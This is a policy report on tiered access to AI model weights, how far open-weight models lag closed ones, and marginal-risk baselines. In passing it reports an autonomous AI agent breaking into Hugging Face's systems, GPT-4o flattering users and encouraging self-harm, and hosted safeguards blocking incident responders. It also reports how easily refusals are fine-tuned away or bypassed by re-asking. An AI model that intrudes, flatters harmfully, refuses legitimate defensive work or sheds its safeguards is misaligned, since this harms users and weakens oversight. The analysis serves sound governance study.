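# When restrictions on AI model weights should loosen as open models catch up

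## Access tiers for model weights and why they lose their point

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Producing the weights is the expensive part of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing. A developer can keep the file and sell access to the model over the internet, which makes it a closed model, or publish the file, which makes it an open-weight model. Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and code private, so open-weight is not quite the same as open source. Other arrangements fall between closed and open-weight, giving some people more access than others. Developers use them to keep dangerous abilities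 away from people who would misuse them. Once someone else publishes a comparable model, these restrictions still burden users, but their benefit is no longer obvious.

### What a holder of weights can do

A developer that offers a model as an online service can read customers' requests, filter them, close accounts or replace the model overnight. It can do none of this to someone who has the weights and runs the model on their own hardware. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily that person can remove the safeguards. Filters outside the model are trivial to switch off. Removing refusals that the developer trained into the model takes slightly more work, because it requires training the model further on examples of the unwanted behaviour (fine-tuning). The best defences withstood only several hundred steps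 of fine-tuning when outside teams attacked them, and even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The same freedom has many harmless uses. A hospital can keep patient records in the building, and a small team can adapt a model to a language that no large company serves.

People who can download a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which puts it well out of reach of a small clinic or a lone hacker using their own equipment.

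### The usual tiers

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the systems developers announced between 2018 and 2022 on a six-level gradient from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.

Vetted users are the next tier out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available to cyberdefenders and life scientists who have passed a verification programme, while anyone who pays can use Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. A developer can therefore serve both tiers from one set of weights without giving the weights to either group. Some vetted users can also download weights. Under the terms of its application form, Google offers the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold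 3*, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, free for non-commercial use, at its sole discretion. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose extending this to the most capable general models by letting credentialed researchers download them, modelled on access to medical databases such as the UK Biobank.

The click-through gate is much weaker. On Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models, an author can require people to request access, but by default the site approves every request once the user has shared some personal information, as Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains. Authors can instead approve requests by hand, and under Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* they can reject a user they earlier accepted. Rejection blocks the user's access to the page but doesn't remove a copy the user has already downloaded. Solaiman considered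 download gates a barrier, but an unreliable one, because researchers share files within their own circles. The weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company first offered the model as a hosted service, which shows how briefly a release stage can last. The only tier more open than the gate is a full download available to everyone.

### What a restricted tier is for, and what it costs

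Anthropic gives a typical reason for restricting Mythos 5.2, which is that a model this capable in cybersecurity and biology could help someone mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. The access tier should deny that help to people who would misuse it without hindering everyone else's work. Preventing misuse depends more on the tier when models are trained on biological data because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, such models have no concept of intent and cannot refuse a request.

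Restricting access to weights limits what researchers can study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or investigating their internals. One reason is that some of this research needs the parameters themselves, which an online service does not expose, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. When only a small group of vetted users can run a model, outsiders also cannot easily check its false-positive rate or the quality of its patches, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). The company that imposed the restriction then holds much of the evidence for or against it.

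Safeguards on hosted models can block defenders while they are responding to an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent, which OpenAI later connected to its own internal security tests, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The response team tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on the commercial models blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and a single incident does not show how often such cases happen. One remedy is a vetted access tier, though defenders have to enrol before an attack. OpenAI's *Trusted access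 for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the expansion of such a tier to thousands of verified individuals, on the view that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Some defenders cannot get access to restricted models. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations an early Mythos model, excluded Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that within six months the firms with access had more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese firms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that price, missing infrastructure or another state's export decision can also cut defenders off. Defenders who have access can lose it, too. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

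For smaller firms, the main drawback of closed models is probably the loss of confidentiality, well ahead of price. Of 18 security practitioners surveyed in *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), 13 named data privacy as a hurdle to using AI and 6 named cost. At list prices, one set of the paper's tests cost about $75 to run on the open model GLM-5.2, $84 on GPT-5.5 and $207 on Claude Opus 4.8. The saving over GPT-5.5 is small, and GLM-5.2 did worse on some of the tasks. But a firm that sends an unredacted incident report to an outside company for redaction has already disclosed what it wanted to protect. Providers also change their hosted models with little explanation, so results drift, which *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (2026) describes as a problem for small manufacturers.

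These problems need different solutions. Opening a model to the paying public instead of only vetted users ends the lockout, provided the safeguards loosen too. It does not help researchers who need the parameters or firms that cannot send their data off-site, because both need the weights themselves.

### The argument for loosening

In mid-2025 Anthropic had flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on aggregate capability benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues used the pair to show how uneven safety practice had become. It also invites an argument that critics of restrictions can make about almost any restricted model:

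1. What justifies a restriction is the dangerous capability it denies to people who would misuse it.
2. A comparable open-weight model already supplies that capability.
3. So the restriction no longer protects anyone.

The third line reads as a conclusion, but it adds the premise that the people the restriction was holding back can and will use the substitute.

Judging whether the restriction ever denied anyone much requires estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. That estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Commey observes that controlled access also protects a developer's subscription revenue and its hold on users, whether or not it improves security. This commercial motive means a restriction can outlast its safety rationale without anyone deciding that it should.

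Whether a comparable model exists depends on how far open models trail closed ones and on what "comparable" means. In recent British government tests of hacking ability, the gap was four to seven months. Commey defines an adequate substitute relative to a particular capability, which seems right, because a model might replace another at finding software flaws but not at carrying out an intrusion unaided. The example of Opus 4 and R1 is weaker than it looks, since the benchmarks did not correspond to Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests.

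That leaves the step from "available" to "protects no one", and the way to test it is to look at restrictions in force, above all that of Claude Mythos in 2026, and ask whom they delayed. Commey's paper has a formal treatment of the case most favourable to opening, in which a hostile state already holds an adequate substitute. The state's capability is then the same under either policy and drops out of the comparison. What remains is

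W(open) − W(controlled) = (Δb + Δh − Δm)/ρ − ΔI

where W is social welfare, Δh the harm per year that defenders prevent with the newly opened model, Δb the change in other yearly benefits, Δm the added misuse by opportunists, ρ the discount rate and ΔI the one-off cost of a release that nobody can undo. Opening is better when Δb + Δh − Δm is larger than ρΔI. With the paper's baseline values, which are illustrative assumptions and not measurements, that requires Δh to exceed about 0.08 in the model's normalised units. So even here the restriction's failure to stop the state does not settle the matter. Defenders have to gain enough from the release to outweigh the casual misuse and the permanence.

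Opportunists don't have access to a substitute that a state has built or stolen, but they do have access to a public download. When the substitute is public, Δm shrinks towards whatever the newly opened model adds to it. The argument for loosening is strongest when the existing download is easy to run and use, and noticeably weaker when it needs 64 processors or an expert.

The importance of expertise is disputed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that restrictions on particular models still delay particular attacks, but by less than the policy debate assumes, because a good scaffold (the software that feeds tasks to a model and checks its output) can make up for a weaker model. One objection comes from the paper's own experiments, in which the assisted system scored nine out of nine and the autonomous one zero out of nine. The assistance rested on months of skilled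 work, so an ordinary attacker would have nothing without the restricted model. The paper answers that policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the skill, and that scaffolds become a commodity once someone publishes them. This answer is convincing about states, but it means that a restriction may still hold back ordinary attackers until a good scaffold is in circulation.

### Why opening is harder to undo than closing

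Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary on the access spectrum at the point where weights become public. After that point, the developer can no longer update filters, watch for misuse, revoke access or shut the model down.

Developers lose the ability to withdraw a faulty model once they release its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done this if the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy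 can share it again. Shared copies also may not keep the original model's refusals, since people have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Because a developer can open a restricted model later but cannot recall published weights, there is good reason to demand more evidence for publishing weights than for withholding them. This reasoning applies only to publication, since a company that opens a vetted service to all paying customers can close it again, even if it cannot take back the answers it has already given. Waiting can also do permanent harm, because a flaw that defenders would have found with the model may let an attacker in meanwhile. Commey also allows for one-off losses while access is controlled, for instance if someone compromises the provider.

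### Four kinds of rule

Rules for loosening a restriction differ in what triggers them and in what happens if nobody acts. Suppose a fictional company, Marlow, offers a chemistry model only to vetted laboratories.

Re-tiering means moving a model to a different access tier after its first release, in this case because the facts that justified the old tier have changed. For example, Marlow opens its service to all paying customers after testers find that a free downloadable model does as well as Marlow's on the same hazardous chemistry tasks.

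Under delayed release, a developer publishes the weights some time after the model is first used or sold. Marlow, for example, commits on launch day to publishing them eighteen months later, whatever its competitors have done by then.

A scheduled review requires someone to reconsider the restriction on a set date but leaves the result open. Marlow's safety panel, for example, meets every six months and may leave everything as it is.

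A sunset rule ends a restriction on a set date unless someone renews it. Marlow's vetting requirement lapses on 1 January unless the panel votes to keep it for another year and gives its reasons in writing.

Important changes can happen between scheduled dates, so Commey would also reopen a release decision whenever new foreign weights appear, running costs fall materially, users are seen removing the safeguards, or promised protections fail to arrive. If Marlow's panel forgets to meet, the model stays closed under scheduled review but opens under the sunset rule. The panel can correct either lapse at its next meeting while the model stays on Marlow's servers, but it cannot undo the lapse of a restriction on downloading the weights.

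## How far open models trail closed ones and when two models count as comparable

A rule that loosens a restriction when open models catch up depends on someone noticing that they have. Most people who measure this report a lag, the time since closed models first reached the capability that the best open-weight model has now. They pick a test, take the open model's score s, and look back for the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high. If t is the day of the count and C(d) is the best closed score up to day d, then

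lag = t − (the earliest day d on which C(d) ≥ s)

A lag therefore belongs to one test and one date, and it can change a good deal when either does.

### The calculation for one model

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the lag in days on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026, the count goes like this:

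1. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The model scores 337.
2. The first publicly available closed model to score 337 or more was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September.
3. From 1 September to 4 November is 64 days, which is the lag at release.
4. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown by another 29 days, to 93.

Open models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so any single figure depends on when the lag is measured. Among the earlier releases Raschka lists, the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. These few figures show no clear trend.

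All of them are backward-looking. To know how long a new restriction will be useful, a company instead needs to estimate how long open models will take to match what it has just built. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, points out that only the backward-looking question can be answered today.

### Measurements from 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used this index and found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months, or about 7 points.

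The gap looks smaller in months than in points. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The mismatch probably arises because closed models' scores rise in jumps, and an open model's lag is counted from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scores 149.7, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is therefore matched to Gemini 3 Pro and given a lag of five months, even though it scores lower. If it had scored 149.9, it would have been matched to GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025), and its lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's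 confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a difference of that size is well within the error.

Epoch's lag is longer for hacking ability. Its cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that most of these test whether a model can build an exploit (code that turns a known flaw into unauthorised access), and mostly not whether it can find the flaw. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on this index with 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview 162 and 165 in April. That puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were by then at 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

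The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own attacks instead of pooling other people's results. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The leading open model in the July study was GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

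The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. Each model had five attempts per task, each capped at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older.

The seven-month figure comes from tests in which a model has to take over a simulated corporate network unaided. The network AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because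 it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. The networks have no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-defended company.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar work for the US government, also tested GLM-5.2. It rated the model's cyber capabilities close to those of Opus 4.6, released in February, but its overall capabilities close only to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so these ratings put it about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. Epoch's figures, by contrast, show a longer lag on cyber than on overall capabilities.

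Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) instead uses data from METR, a group that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's fit has open models trailing closed ones by about 4.4 months. In the same fit, closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. Mozilla says that both kinds of model can do jobs of under eight hours and that neither can do jobs of more than twelve. These cutoffs are too neat, because a model that succeeds half the time at one length will fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones. But they are useful for thinking about restrictions, because withholding the closed model matters only for tasks between those two lengths.

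### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag vary partly because the lag itself differs between abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a public leaderboard for building web pages, but Mozilla found it well behind Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI and Epoch disagree on whether open models lag more or less in cyber than in general ability, which is a reason not to assume a fixed relation between the two lags.

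AISI's and Epoch's estimates differ partly because they use different dates. AISI counted from the day an open model came out, whereas Epoch's cyber figure is a mid-October reading for GLM-5.3, which had already been out for a while. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that CAISI published an assessment of the model on 17 September. Using that date makes Epoch's lag a month shorter and puts it comfortably inside AISI's range, which removes most of the apparent disagreement.

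Tuning to benchmarks matters more. The analysis of 17 benchmarks separates nine whose questions are public from eight whose questions are wholly or partly private. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. Open models are now four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

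*How far behind are open models?* favours the explanation that developers of open models train towards the public tests or fail to filter the questions out of their training data. The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. People who run these tests often use outside hosts for the open models, and those hosts sometimes serve a subtly degraded version. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could inflate the scores of its closed models. Even allowing for this, public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, and a re-tiering rule based on them would tend to take effect too early.

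Limited effort by testers, by contrast, can make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not optimize its software for the open models, and it says its results probably understate their abilities slightly. A criminal group that spends months on a scaffold could get better results than a tester who spends an afternoon. The comparison also depends on the budget. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would have looked equal if the test had stopped at step 11.

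Counting closed models that the public cannot use could only lengthen the lag. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch's cyber index includes Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organisations. Even an ordinary launch can leave the release date unclear. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October. These uncertainties hardly matter for a tier decision, because a company knows when its own model was ready.

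Once most models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, and an open model seems to have caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the history into three eras, each with its own tests. It finds that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model halves with each new era. Their lag behind the current closed leader may still have barely changed, because better closed models have usually appeared by the time an open model matches the era's first.

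### The forecast that the lag would reach zero

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on about 3 December 2026. That date gave *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) its title.

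Dborin had little confidence in the line. Repeating the exercise on 18 Artificial Analysis measures gave an average lag of just under five months, which stayed almost flat over the whole period. Coding accounted for much of the apparent convergence. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately.

On 3 December, when the June trend implied the gap would close, Raschka's count still put open models 93 days behind. This is an imperfect test of the forecast, because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin used the Intelligence Index, whose component tests change from version to version. But a three-month gap is far from the zero that the trend implied. A developer that had trusted the trend and committed to publishing its best model's weights on 3 December would have released a model that no open model could yet match,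 at least on Raschka's index. Relying on an extension of Mozilla's fit would risk the same mistake. In that fit, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months, so extending both lines gives parity in about eleven months.

### What "comparable" has to mean for a tier decision

To decide whether to change a particular model's access tier, a company has to compare that model with the best open-weight substitute on the ability that led it to restrict access. An average lag between open and closed models can't settle the decision.

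That ability is usually narrower than a field such as cybersecurity. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores for GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5 that point in different directions:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The open model is slightly ahead on CyberGym. But CyberGym gives the model a description of an old flaw and requires only an input that crashes the program, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models already score about as high as the test allows. Mythos 5 is far ahead on the two harder tests, which require working exploits. A company that restricts a model because it can build exploits should compare models on that ability, using a test that the stronger model still partly fails. The company should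 also check which version of each model the testers ran. Some commentators concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview partly because several published scores came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

Open and closed models should be compared without their safeguards. A refusal lowers a model's score without lowering its ability, and people who hold the weights can remove refusals. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in that contrast, though AISI's experience with open models is consistent with it. Someone who tested both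 models with their safeguards on could find the open one more useful to an attacker and call the restriction pointless, even though the closed model was more capable and had only refused to answer. If the company then published the closed model's weights, attackers could remove the refusals and use its greater ability.

This standard is stricter than necessary for a smaller step, such as opening a hosted service to all paying customers. A stronger model with effective safeguards may help an attacker less than a weaker model with none. For such a step, the company should also compare how much help an attacker can get from its safeguarded service and from the downloadable model.

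How much cost matters in comparing models depends on whom the restriction is meant to stop. At the developers' list prices, one full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per run rather than per success, and V4-Pro did not get as far. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the open model was still much cheaper: $6.12 for GLM-5.2 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and $0.28 for V4-Pro against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

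These prices are for models that someone else hosts. An attacker who wants privacy needs their own hardware, and the best open models need a lot of it. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor twenty-three points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor matched the frontier within a year. A lone attacker with a home computer may therefore be several months further behind the frontier than a gang renting servers. Epoch's testers spent about $1,000 on each working Firefox exploit they got from GLM-5.3, which might deter a casual attacker but not an organised group.

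"Comparable" can mean equal, or it can mean capable enough to cause the same kind of harm. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. In October, Epoch's cyber index had GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. These can both be right, because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, which is what worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview, but does so less well. A restriction meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation no longer serves its purpose once an open model has that ability, but a restriction meant to keep the best tool from attackers still does if the closed model is better. Before a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights, it seems sensible to require that the open model equal the closed one even at the low end of the error range.

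### One restricted model under two indexes

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Marlow, the fictional company from the previous section, launches a general-purpose model that equals the best closed models both overall and at hacking. Because of the hacking, it admits only vetted security firms. It promises to open the service to all paying customers once an open-weight model is comparable, but doesn't name a test. If open models go on trailing as they did in 2026, the opening date depends on the index and on whose measurements one extends:

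| Lags applied | Match on a general index | Match on a cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 4 months general, 6 to 7 cyber | 1 July 2027 | September 2027 |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2: 6 months general, 4 cyber | early September 2027 | mid-July 2027 |

With Epoch's lags, using the general index would open Marlow's model to unvetted users two to three months before any downloadable model could match it at hacking. In the meantime, people the vetting had kept out could get help from it that was not available elsewhere, unless Marlow's safeguards stopped them. With CAISI's lags, using the general index would keep unvetted defenders waiting nearly two months after attackers had an equivalent model. A restriction tied to a general index can therefore end too early or too late, because the index measures overall capability rather than the hacking ability that prompted the restriction.

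The dates can differ much more if the model is unusually strong in one area. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If Marlow's model had the same lead in cyber capability but were otherwise ordinary, a rule based on the general index would still open it in July 2027, using Epoch's lags, but open models might not match it on the cyber index until the spring of 2028. AISI measured its own lag of four to seven months on open models that had at best caught up with the closed models of February 2026, and it similarly warns against treating that figure as a prediction of how soon open models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

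## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Suppose testers have shown that an open-weight model matches a restricted one on the ability that prompted the restriction. The case for loosening also needs a claim about harm, namely that letting more people use the restricted model would now make little difference. Marginal risk measures that difference:

marginal risk = E[harm with the release] − E[harm without it]

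E is the expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. The release can be any loosening, from opening a hosted service to publishing weights. Absolute risk is the total expected harm, with nothing subtracted. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and leave little data. A tester can measure how much further people get on a task with a model than without it, even if nobody knows how likely an attack is.

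Most disputes are about the second term. Nobody can observe the world without the release, so whoever makes the estimate has to choose a description of that world, called the baseline.

### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

An MIT study showed that language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but it did not test whether a web search or a closed model would do the same. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) to help prevent this kind of mistake. Their summary for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI presents the MIT study as a cautionary tale and adds that researchers without a clear method "can end up talking past each other". The paper cites two later studies in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for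 a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

Their framework adapts threat modelling from computer security and has six steps. One of the paper's worked cases is sexual images that people fake of others without their consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
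2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take such images down, and a non-profit coordinates the removal of known ones.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the result, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop.
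5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so containing them is hopeless, but a crackdown on versions tailored to this purpose is feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already in circulation.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here. Using the same steps, they found a low marginal risk for the automated search for software flaws. Tools for finding flaws had existed for years, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models this way. That assessment dates from February 2024. GLM-5.3 can now build complete exploits by itself, and anyone repeating the assessment would need to consider that ability separately. The researchers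 also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. A restricted tier can secure that advantage for some defenders but prevent others from having it.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could still be right about the danger, but they did not alone show that open models had increased it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, notes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

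The six steps cannot determine a model's tier, and Kapoor and colleagues do not offer them for that purpose. The framework includes no method for weighing marginal risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it, and it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### What to compare a release with

An assessor can compare a new model with a world without AI, where people have only search engines, textbooks and ordinary software, or with the tools available in a fixed past year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessments of risk before safeguards. A developer can also use its own previous model as the baseline, which is convenient because it can run both models under the same conditions.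 Several companies' safety policies also allow comparison with competitors' models.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline leaves it out, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The name "pre-AI" is a little misleading, since ChatGPT existed in 2023, but such a baseline usefully stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline shifts each time a more dangerous model is released.

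Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. Inconsistent terminology makes this worse. The Frontier Model Forum uses "marginal risk" only for comparisons with the current ecosystem and calls a fixed baseline a "static historical standard", while Alaga and Chen treat both as baselines for marginal risk. Two companies can therefore both report a low marginal risk while using different kinds of baseline.

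Closed models need particular care in a post-AI baseline, because one that reliably refuses dangerous requests gives a misuser very little, however capable it is. But Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work. Concordia AI and Z.ai propose lighter checks for open-weight releases well below the closed frontier. This could miss an increase in risk, because such a release may still be the most capable model that a misuser can get dangerous help from.

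### The same release on two baselines

Suppose Marlow, the fictional company from earlier sections, is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking. A rival has already published a similar one. Marlow's analysts estimate how many serious attacks to expect each year, depending on which of the two models people can download. The numbers are invented:

| Models available for download | Expected serious attacks per year |
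|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Marlow's only | 50 |
| The rival's only | 50 |
| Both | 52 |

On a pre-AI baseline, Marlow compares a world with only its own model to a world with neither model, and the marginal risk is 50 − 10 = 40 attacks a year. On a post-AI baseline, the rival's model already exists, so the marginal risk is 52 − 50 = 2 attacks a year. Both calculations involve the same model and the same people misusing it.

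The rival could do the same calculation with Marlow's model in the baseline and also get 2. The two companies would then report four additional attacks between them, although their models together account for 42. Forty of those attacks would happen if only one of the models were available, so neither company counts them when it takes the other's model as given. This is why Alaga and Chen worry that each model can look safe while the total becomes unacceptable.

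Percentages can also obscure the size of a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Marlow's two extra attacks are a 4% increase on 50. For a kind of crime with 5,000 cases a year, a 4% increase would be 200 more cases.

A decision about one restriction should in principle use the post-AI baseline, because marginal risk is defined relative to what would happen without this release, and the rival's model would still exist. The pre-AI baseline is suited to deciding whether the overall danger has grown enough to need new defences or a common rule for all developers. A small increase in risk over the post-AI baseline is not evidence that the increase over the pre-AI baseline is acceptable.

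The post-AI baseline also depends on timing. Suppose the rival's model does not exist yet and Marlow expects it in six months. Publishing now would raise expected attacks over those six months from 5 to 25, and after that the difference would fall to 2 a year. An analyst who counted the rival's model as already available would estimate 1 extra attack in the first six months instead of 20. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if competitors' expected systems counted towards the baseline, each company might behave recklessly in part because it expected the others to. It seems safer to include only models that people can already obtain, at least when deciding whether to do something as permanent as publishing weights.

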